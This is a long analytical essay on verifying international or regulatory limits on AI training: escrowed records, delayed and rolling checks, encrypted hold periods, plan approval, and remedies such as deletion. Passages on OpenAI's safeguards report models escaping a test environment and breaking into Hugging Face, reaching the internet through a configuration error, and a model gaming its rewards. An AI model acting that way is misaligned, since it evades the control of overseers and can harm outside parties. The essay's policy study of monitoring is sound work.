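Speed matters most to companies, though a state in a military race would feel the same pressure. Any check that pauses a run adds expense and delay, and Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. On a $100 million run, those overheads would be $1 million and $20 million. He adds that, judging by the history of arms control, the strictest possible measures may make states less likely to comply.

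A later check adds a small storage cost, because the developer has to keep its records until the verifier has finished with them. If a developer finishes a run every 100 days and waits 180 days for each check, it has to store up to three sets of records at once. With 1.2 petabytes of checkpoints per run, as in the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, the drives would cost about $160,000.

Waiting also lets the two sides use a separate trusted cluster instead of running the verifier's software on the training machines, where each side could try to steal the other's secrets. In the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, nothing enters or leaves unless both sides consent. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every storage device there if someone attacks the site. For extreme security, the two sides could disconnect the centre from all networks and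 bring in encrypted files by hand, carrying the keys separately. Harack and colleagues suggest this only where nobody needs a quick result.

A separate cluster also protects the verifier's secret tests. Shavit compares this secrecy to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

A separate cluster is probably more important to states than to companies. A company can usually go to court if its own government leaks its secrets, but a state has no recourse if a rival steals its secrets.

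### Escrow: commit now, open later

Escrow lets a developer delay the check without gaining time to invent a false history. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. A 2005 report from the US National Academies suggested that states exchange hashes of their full stockpile declarations and reveal the contents gradually, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025). *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) took this up as a way to get early commitments from states that were reluctant to declare their warheads. *Deferred Verification* (Podvig and Rodgers, 2017) proposed declarations of nuclear material that would be legally binding at once but checked later.

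The most detailed version came from Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). They wanted to break a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear and missile sites before it would make a deal. North Korea feared that, if the talks collapsed, the list would tell the United States exactly what to bomb. Their escrow works as follows:

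1. North Korea divides its map into a grid of 151,200 points, a mile or so apart. For each point, it writes an entry that describes the site there or states that there is none.
2. It adds two random numbers to an entry. One is its own and stops anyone from guessing the contents. The other comes from the inspectors and proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving it.
3. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. North Korea hands over only the final hash, which its diplomats could carry on a piece of paper.
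4. To open one site, North Korea reveals that entry and the 18 other hashes needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matches, the entry was in the original declaration. The United States learns nothing about any other point.
5. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the entry. The two sides then move on to another site, at whatever pace the negotiations allow.

An entry can also have layers. North Korea could first reveal that a site stores weapons, and only later, before an inspection, how many.

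Because every point on the map has an entry, the United States can also test whether the list is complete. If it suspects a place, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea has to show whether the escrow lists a site there. If a site is listed, both sides can wait for a later inspection. If not, inspectors go there to check that nothing forbidden is happening. North Korea would therefore take a considerable risk by leaving a site out.

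The escrow has to stay secure for as long as it stays closed. If someone finds a practical way to make two files with the same hash, as researchers eventually did for the older hash function SHA-1, the declaring state could swap one entry for another. Perry's system for tracking warheads reduces this risk by using an American and a Russian hash function together, so a forger would have to break both. Neither country has to rely on the other's hash function alone.

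Harack and colleagues suggest escrow for AI agreements. A developer could make each entry a segment of training, with its data, settings and checkpoints. To open one segment in a run of 10,000, the developer would need to supply only 14 other hashes. Cankaya includes a similar requirement in a list of rules that governments might agree on. Developers would give at least one independent body commitments to all their checkpoints and the training data in between, without revealing either. A verifier that suspected a certain data centre of training a model in a certain week could also require the developer to show whether the escrow listed a run there.

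However, AI has no equivalent of the fifth step. Inspectors can visit a missile site and count the missiles, but they can't visit a finished training run, so the verifier has to rely on replay and on records from outside devices.

### Shortening the lag

An agreement can start with a long lag between commitment and opening, then shorten it as the parties come to trust the process. Harack and colleagues propose this but give no timetable, so the figures here are only illustrative.

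Suppose a developer commits to its records every day and opens each day's records 180 days later. For the first 180 days, the verifier sees none of the records. The lag then stays the same for another 180 days, while the parties find out whether the records pass the verifier's checks and whether any secrets leak. After that, the lag shrinks by one day every four days until it reaches a week.

| Day of the agreement | Lag | Latest day whose records are open |
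|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 days | Day 0 |
| 360 | 180 days | Day 180 |
| 720 | 90 days | Day 630 |
| 960 | 30 days | Day 930 |
| 1,052 | 7 days | Day 1,045 |

Reducing the lag slowly spares the developer a sudden disclosure. If the lag dropped from 180 days to 90 overnight, the developer would have to open 90 days of records at once. Under this schedule, it opens five days' worth every four days. If a record fails a check or a secret gets out, the parties can keep the lag where it is until they have dealt with the problem.

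A cautious schedule leaves deterrence weak for a long time. In the earlier example of a forbidden model worth $50 million a month, a $300 million penalty deterred cheating only if the verifier found the breach within about 100 days of the end of training. If each check takes 30 days, the lag has to fall below 70 days, which doesn't happen under this schedule until day 800.

Harack and colleagues describe two other ways to phase in checks. States could exempt a limited number of sites or computing jobs from some checks at first, and reduce the number over time. The number and size of the exemptions would still hint at how much of a state's computing power goes to military AI. Alternatively, a neutral third party could do the first inspections and put its reports in escrow, so that the rival state would see them only after a delay. That delay could also shrink over time.

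### False records in escrow

Escrow stops a developer from changing its record, but the record may have been false from the start. Harack and colleagues warn that an unopened escrow could contain "some kind of lie", and that a long lag could keep the lie hidden. Under the schedule above, a developer that commits to a false record on the first day knows that nobody will look at it for six months.

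Random early openings take away that certainty. Suppose the escrow holds 200 records, of which ten are false, and the verifier opens ten at random in the first month. The chance that all ten are true is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) = 0.59,

so the chance of opening at least one false record is about 41%. If the verifier opens ten more each month, the chance reaches 81% after three months and 95% after five, which is still within the 180 days. By then the developer has had to open a quarter of its records early. If that is too much, the parties could limit early openings to the less sensitive parts of each record.

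The developer must not choose which records to open. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to decide the order, starting with sites that the United States already knows about. A developer that chose the order could open 190 true records before it had to open a false one, and each true record would raise the verifier's confidence without good reason.

The verifier may also open a false record without recognising it as false. If its tests expose only half of the false records it opens, the chance of success in the first month falls from 41% to about 23%. Moon suggests choosing challenges that the verifier can compare with its own intelligence. For example, if electricity data show that a data centre was running at full power in a week when the developer reported little training, the verifier could ask to open that week's records.

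Perry's system also requires each side to prove, with each commitment, that the new entry follows from the last one under the agreed rules. For example, if a warhead's journey by train must take 72 to 80 hours and a blizzard adds a day, the state can't produce the usual proof and must report and explain an exception. A training record could come with similar proofs, such as a proof that total compute never exceeds the limit. Requiring these proofs would expose an inconsistent record immediately, without opening it, but would not expose a false record that is consistent with the rules.

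Perry argues that states have good reason not to falsify their warhead records. The United States and Russia already track their warheads in databases, and keeping a second, false set of records would increase the risk of losing a weapon. Satellites and intercepted messages could also expose the deception.

This argument is weaker for AI. Developers need accurate logs to resume a run or find out why it went wrong, but they could keep those logs and give the verifier an altered copy. Confusing the two might waste some computing time, far less serious than losing a warhead. A verifier of AI training therefore needs early openings and outside evidence more than a verifier of warheads does.

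### Why both sides may prefer a short delay

A developer that expects to follow the rules also wants to know that its rivals are following them. Harack and colleagues argue that fast detection can sustain cooperation even between governments that care little about the distant future, because a cheater then benefits only briefly before the other side responds.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two states limit their AI training, and each gains c per month while both comply. A state that cheats gains b per month until the other finds out. The agreement then collapses, and each gains only d per month. Let x be the value today of a benefit that arrives at the moment of discovery, as a share of the same benefit now. Averaged over time, cheating is worth b(1 − x) + dx per month, so compliance is at least as good if

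x ≥ (b − c) ÷ (b − d).

If c is 3, d is 1 and b is 21, x must be at least 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9. When discovery takes 180 days, a state will comply only if it values next year's benefits at 81% or more of this year's. The minimum falls to 65% for a delay of 90 days, 28% for 30 days and less than 1% for seven days. A government might put a low value on next year's benefits because it faces an election or doubts that the agreement will last. With a 180-day delay, such doubts could themselves cause the agreement to fail.

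In the model, a cheater's advantage ends when the other side finds out, so the model understates the danger if cheating could give a state a permanent lead. The model's delay includes the time the check takes, so a seven-day lag followed by a 30-day replay counts as 37 days.

The argument applies mainly to states, which must enforce agreements by responding to each other's breaches. A company under domestic law knows that courts can punish its competitors later. But it may still want quick checks, because they could reveal an honest mistake before it affects several models, as Anthropic's reward-code error did.

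A developer wants a long delay to protect its secrets, but a short one because it fears that others will cheat. A state that trusts the trusted cluster more than it trusts its rival should prefer a short delay, which is one reason to expect delays to shrink as the technology proves reliable.

### When to worry about a request for delay

Delaying the check can fairly be called "a feature, not a bug" if the developer commits promptly and delays only opening the commitment. The verifier then loses time but no evidence, and can still apply tests invented in the meantime. The agreement must also be able to tolerate the harm a forbidden model could do before discovery. A six-month delay may be reasonable for a rule on reporting training data if it gets a wary government to sign, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban on models that could give one state a decisive military advantage.

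A verifier can learn little about a developer's honesty from a request for delay, because honest developers also have good reasons to ask for one. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer intends to cheat. If all developers who intend to cheat would ask for a 180-day delay, and 90% of honest developers would too, the request raises that chance only to 11%.

The developer's response to safeguards is much more informative. Suppose the verifier accepts the 180 days but asks for daily commitments and a few random early openings. If 80% of cheating developers would refuse and only 10% of honest ones would, a refusal raises the chance that the developer is cheating from 10% to 47%. These percentages are invented, but honest developers should find the safeguards easier to accept than cheating developers would. Daily commitments reveal almost nothing, and early openings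 can take place on a trusted cluster.

Even then, a refusal isn't proof, because a government can obstruct for other reasons, as Saddam Hussein did. The verifier can test the developer's explanation by offering to shorten the lag only for facts that would help a rival little, such as whether a run stayed below the compute limit. A developer worried about revealing its training methods has little reason to refuse. If it still insists on 180 days, or keeps asking for the full lag after years of checks without a leak, secrecy no longer explains the request.

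## Limiting the harm of late detection

Even if a developer's records stay closed for months, an agreement can restrict the model in the meantime. It can keep the weights locked until the check is over, require approval of the training plan, or let the verifier check the run in instalments. All of these measures also burden honest developers, mostly by delaying them.

### Holding the model back

During a hold period, the developer may not use its finished model, or may use it only in agreed ways. The strictest version encrypts the weights. Harack and colleagues describe training hardware that guarantees encryption at set points, with keys from the developer, the verifier or both. If each side has a key, a copy of the model is useless until both agree to unlock it.

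A toy example shows why one key isn't enough to recover the weights. Suppose one digit of a weight is 7, the developer's secret digit is 5 and the verifier's is 8. The hardware adds all three and stores only the last digit of the sum, which is 0. A developer who knows the 0 and the 5 learns nothing about the weight, because each possible value of the verifier's digit gives a different answer. Someone with both secrets can compute 0 − 5 − 8 = −13 and add 20 to recover the 7. A real system would encrypt the whole model with one short key and split that key between the developer and the verifier in this way.

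The milder version is confinement. The developer can run the model, but only in a data centre where guards and network monitors make sure no copy of the weights leaves. Safety testing takes weeks anyway, so a 30-day hold that allowed testing might delay a release very little. The developer would mainly lose internal use, such as coding or research help. If the model is worth $50 million a month, as in the earlier example of a forbidden model, a 30-day ban on all use costs an honest developer $50 million.

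A hold fails if the developer copies the weights before it starts. A checkpoint from day 99 of a 100-day run is nearly as good as the final model, so the encryption has to cover every checkpoint. The verifier also has to trust the hardware throughout the run, because the chips need unencrypted weights to train. That trust may not be justified in a data centre on a rival's territory. Harack and colleagues cite a RAND report which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand sustained attacks from the most capable ones. They also point out that a state leaving an agreement might seize whatever is on its soil. Hardware that stops working when someone removes it would help. Many nuclear weapons have a comparable safeguard, in the form of locks that prevent unauthorised use.

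The verifier could also abuse its key by refusing to release a rival's model. The parties could set a deadline after which the key becomes available unless the verifier has presented a failed test. But a developer with something to hide would try to stall until the deadline, so the countdown should pause whenever the developer is late with its records.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has adopted a narrow hold. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this on 30 November as an experiment. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. He also proposed a law requiring such a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, which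 a government agency could extend.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much such waits would delay automation by AI. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of its research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

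Anthropic's rule does not include a check of how it trained the model. The wait ends after 14 days, even if no one has looked at the transcript, and it restricts only one kind of use. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post, says that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly an employee's access, might be able to check which work the company exempts. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some.

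A 14-day hold for verification would probably be too short. The check in the earlier example of detection delay took 76 days after training, so it would have outlasted a 60-day hold but not a 90-day one.

### Approving the plan first

Under greenlighting, chips stay locked until the verifier has approved a training plan. Some of the checking therefore happens before the run, and the later check only has to establish that the developer followed the approved plan. For this to work, the licence that unlocks the chips should contain a hash of the plan, so that the developer can't swap in another plan without leaving a mismatch.

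Approval can also come with conditions. Shavit suggests better security against theft of the model, more access for auditors, or a promise to obey rules on the model's use. A verifier could also require a hold period. Harack and colleagues suggest that the approved training code might have to include a place where the verifier's tests can run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements, three of which combine approval before the run with an audit afterwards.

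The cost of a review depends on whether the chips sit idle while it happens. If a 100-day run costs $100 million, each idle day costs about $1 million, so a ten-day review with the chips idle costs about $10 million. A developer can avoid most of this by submitting its next plan while the current run is still going. Changes during a run, such as the one Anthropic made when Claude Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards, are harder to handle. If the verifier had to approve each one, the developer would lose more time and might put off a fix that would make the model safer.

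Approval doesn't stop a developer who submits a false plan or trains on chips that have no lock. It is also of limited use for reinforcement learning, because most of the training data don't exist at the time of approval. If the verifier controls the licences, it can delay a rival's permitted work by approving plans slowly. If the licensing system is on the developer's territory, the developer's government could seize it and unlock the chips. Harack and colleagues leave the choice between these arrangements to the negotiators.

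Anthropic recently imposed a similar delay on itself, postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest because it wanted better alignment and better security for the weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", since US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. No outside body had to approve the decision, and Anthropic will decide when its standard has been met.

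WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants government to be able to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that government should have this power, but expects bitter disputes over when to use it because risk assessment is still so poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A verifier could at least count that, while judging what a model will be capable of before it is trained is largely guesswork.

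### Checking a run in instalments

With rolling checks, the verifier looks at a run each time its compute use reaches one of several set fractions of the limit. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. The EU's AI Act has a weaker rule of this kind, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will.

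The right fraction depends on how fast the developer can train. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a cluster of 100,000 chips does 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day, so that it reaches the limit in 29 days. A warning at 80% leaves the verifier about six days to act. A cluster of a million chips would reach the limit in 2.9 days, and the same warning would leave 14 hours. If the verifier needs L days, the warning has to come at

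1 − L × r ÷ H

of the limit, where r is the number of operations the cluster does per day and H is the limit. For seven days' notice, this gives 76% for the cluster of 100,000 chips and about 40% for one of 250,000. For a million chips the result is negative, which means that seven days' notice is possible only if the verifier hears about the run before it starts.

A customer can avoid the warnings by splitting its run among several cloud companies. If five companies each see 20% of the limit, none will issue a warning set at 50% unless they compare their records. Such a scheme also does not cover chips that a developer owns.

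Counting operations on the chips themselves would close both gaps. In one design that Ansari reviews, small security circuits on each chip hold an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. The verifier could give each chip enough allowance for a tenth of the run and top it up only if the last tenth passed its check. H100s already have operation counters, but they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so a determined developer could probably falsify the counts.

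A count of operations gives no information about the data, so to enforce a rule about data or methods, the verifier has to replay part of each instalment or run its other tests on it. This need not increase the total work, because the verifier can replay 30 segments after each tenth of the run instead of 299 at the end.

### The same breach under three arrangements

In the earlier example of detection delay, a developer trains a trillion-weight model for 100 days, starts using banned data on day 30, and earns $50 million a month from the finished model. Suppose 100 of the run's 10,000 segments contain banned data, and those segments are spread evenly over the last 70 days. Replaying 299 randomly chosen segments then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

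Without a hold, the violator uses the model from day 100 until the verifier confirms the breach on day 176. By then the violator has earned about $127 million from the model.

With a 30-day hold alone, the violator can still use the model from day 130, which gives it 46 days of use, worth about $77 million, before the verifier finishes. To prevent this, the parties also have to speed up the check so that it finishes before the hold ends. They can do so if the developer sends its checkpoints during the run, inspectors arrive by appointment on day 100, and the trusted cluster is as large as the developer's. The replays then end on day 103 and the dispute on day 124, so the violator gains nothing unless it has already copied the weights.

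With rolling checks, the verifier replays 30 segments every ten days, which takes three days on a trusted cluster a tenth as large as the developer's. The first instalment with banned data ends on day 40. The chance that a replay has failed is 35% by day 43, 58% by day 53 and about 93% by day 93, a week before the run would end. If the agreement requires the developer to pause after a failed replay, a developer caught this way never gets a finished model.

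| Arrangement | Verifier confirms the breach | Violator's use of the finished model before then | Honest developer's wait after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | Day 176 | 76 days ($127 million) | None |
| 30-day hold, slow check | Day 176 | 46 days ($77 million) | 30 days |
| 30-day hold, fast check | Day 124 | None | 3 days, if the hold ends once the run passes |
| Rolling checks with a short final hold | 58% chance by day 74 | None | 3 days |

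(In the first three rows, the verifier finds the breach. In all four arrangements there is a 5% chance that it finds nothing and the violator keeps the model.)

The short final hold in the last row is necessary because a violator who knows the schedule would save the banned data for the last ten days. The verifier could not detect the breach until day 103, and by then an unprotected model could have been copied anywhere.

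A half-trained model may be useful too. At the rate of improvement Rahman uses, training methods double in efficiency about every seven and a half months. A run stopped halfway has therefore used as much effective compute as a complete run of the same size would have used seven and a half months earlier. If the agreement is meant to prevent a certain capability, the first instalments need to be small enough that the model can't acquire that capability during them.

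False alarms do more harm in rolling checks than in a check at the end, because they interrupt training. If 0.4% of honest segments fail, as happened in OVIG's tests before it widened the tolerance, 300 replays would average 1.2 false alarms per run. With a 21-day pause for each, an honest developer would lose about 25 days, or $25 million. Letting training continue during a dispute would avoid this delay, but it would give a violator three more weeks of training.

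### Moving the checks earlier

This is a practical reason to start with checks after training, as Harack and colleagues suggest, and extend them to earlier phases. During the first runs, a failed replay would start an investigation without stopping any training, and the parties would learn how often honest runs fail. Once false alarms were rare, they could check in instalments and let a failed replay pause a run. They could add approval before training last, when both sides trusted the facility that examined the plans.

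This order also suits the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the leading chip companies started in January 2027, most chips wouldn't have these controls until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Replay on a trusted cluster doesn't need them. An agreement could also start with the newest chips, which numbered a few million when Harack and colleagues wrote, and add older ones later.

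The verifier would have its weakest powers in the first years, and the parties might never agree to the next step. A government used to late checks may see no reason to accept stricter ones. Setting a date for each stage in the original agreement would help, with a right to postpone a stage if a specific test of the technology fails.

If an agreement expands slowly, its rules can also fall behind improvements in training methods. At the present rate of improvement, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, or 27 times fewer. An agreement that needed those three years to move from late checks to approval would then have to require approval for runs of that smaller size to cover the same model, and many more developers could afford such runs.

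### OpenAI's reviews and monitoring

OpenAI already has checks at several stages, though they are internal and mostly concern how models behave. In September 2026 it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its stated aspiration was for these to be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The rules it set out in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, require a model to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

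*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) provides technical backing for part of this. It describes Control Room, a central system that gives each research job an identification number. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs model output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If staff or a monitoring system have ended the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail.

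This resembles a licence that the verifier can withdraw during a run, except that OpenAI issues it to itself. Refusing requests for output should stop reinforcement learning, which needs new attempts from the model. It would not stop pretraining, which doesn't need the model to generate anything.

OpenAI also monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript before a person decides what to do. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it three minutes later,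 while the run was still going.

OpenAI also replayed the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new safeguards raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran this test, so the result probably overstates how well the safeguards work, but the alarm could have come many hours later and still preceded the break-in.

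OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that it tracks these warnings across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. This makes them a rolling check, and a much faster one than any replay scheme. However, they are triggered by the model's misbehaviour, and a model trained on banned data, or with more compute than an agreement allowed, could behave well throughout. The warnings also go to the developer, so they help it catch its own mistakes but don't protect others if it is dishonest.

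### Auditors under the White House accord

Outsiders are beginning to get some of this evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they have until 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should measure.

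In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it says support its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the assessors can access checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

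Apollo's part comes closest to a check on how OpenAI trained its models. Six people will work inside the company for four months, and one of the four claims they will assess is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

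Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The scope of the assessments is a greater limitation for verification. As OpenAI and Apollo describe them, nobody will replay training to check whether the records are true, or count chips to find undeclared runs. The assessors would still be well placed to notice an accident like OpenAI's exposure of written reasoning to its graders, which outsiders had missed for months.

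### What a regulator can undo

If a check finds a breach after the model is in use, a regulator can try to have the model deleted. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered this several times. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. The order required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The app's owners had to pay $1.5 million, delete data collected illegally from children under 13 and destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

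These orders show that a regulator can treat a model as the proceeds of a violation, even if the model is harmless. But the remedy can come late. By the FTC's account, Everalbum had begun building training sets from its users' photos in 2017, more than three years before the settlement. The FTC also acted on grounds of deception and children's privacy, so it would need another legal basis to order a developer to delete a model for using too much compute.

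Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the AI Act, it can request documents about a model's training and seek access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

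This is a strong remedy against a company that wants to sell in Europe, but it does less about the other ways a company gains from late discovery. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could probably use a model in its own research for months before these powers applied. Withdrawing a model in Europe also doesn't stop anyone from using it elsewhere. The Act attaches duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but doesn't forbid training them.

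An international verifier could go further by switching off hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which include kill-switches for chips, and treat a complete shutdown as the last resort if monitoring leaves too much doubt. If all the chips are in a few monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to each facility from a single point. That stops further training and use there, but it also stops a great deal of permitted work and doesn't affect any copy of the weights elsewhere.

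Deletion fails mainly because other copies exist. A regulator can order a company to delete its copy of a model and swear that none remain, but it can't order people it doesn't know about to do the same. If the model's weights can be downloaded, thousands of such people may have copies.

The model's outputs are even harder to recall. If the forbidden model in the example writes 10 billion tokens a day for customers during its 76 days of use, it produces 760 billion tokens. If only 1% of them end up on public web pages, other developers may collect 7.6 billion tokens for their own training sets, usually without knowing where they came from. The violator can also deliberately publish the most useful outputs. Sheng and colleagues found that a small set of saved attempts can pass on most of what a model gained from reinforcement learning. An order like the FTC's could also cover successors, but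 someone would first have to show which models had learned from the forbidden one.

Deletion is much easier if the model never left its hold. When every copy is encrypted with a split key, the verifier only has to destroy its part of the key, which it can do without entering the developer's data centre. Rolling checks also reduce how much work the developer loses. In the example, the verifier has already checked the first 30 days of training when a replay fails on day 53. The developer can return to the day 30 checkpoint and continue with permitted data, so it loses 23 days of work, or about $23 million. Without rolling checks, it would lose 70 days and have far more reason to dispute the finding or hide a copy.
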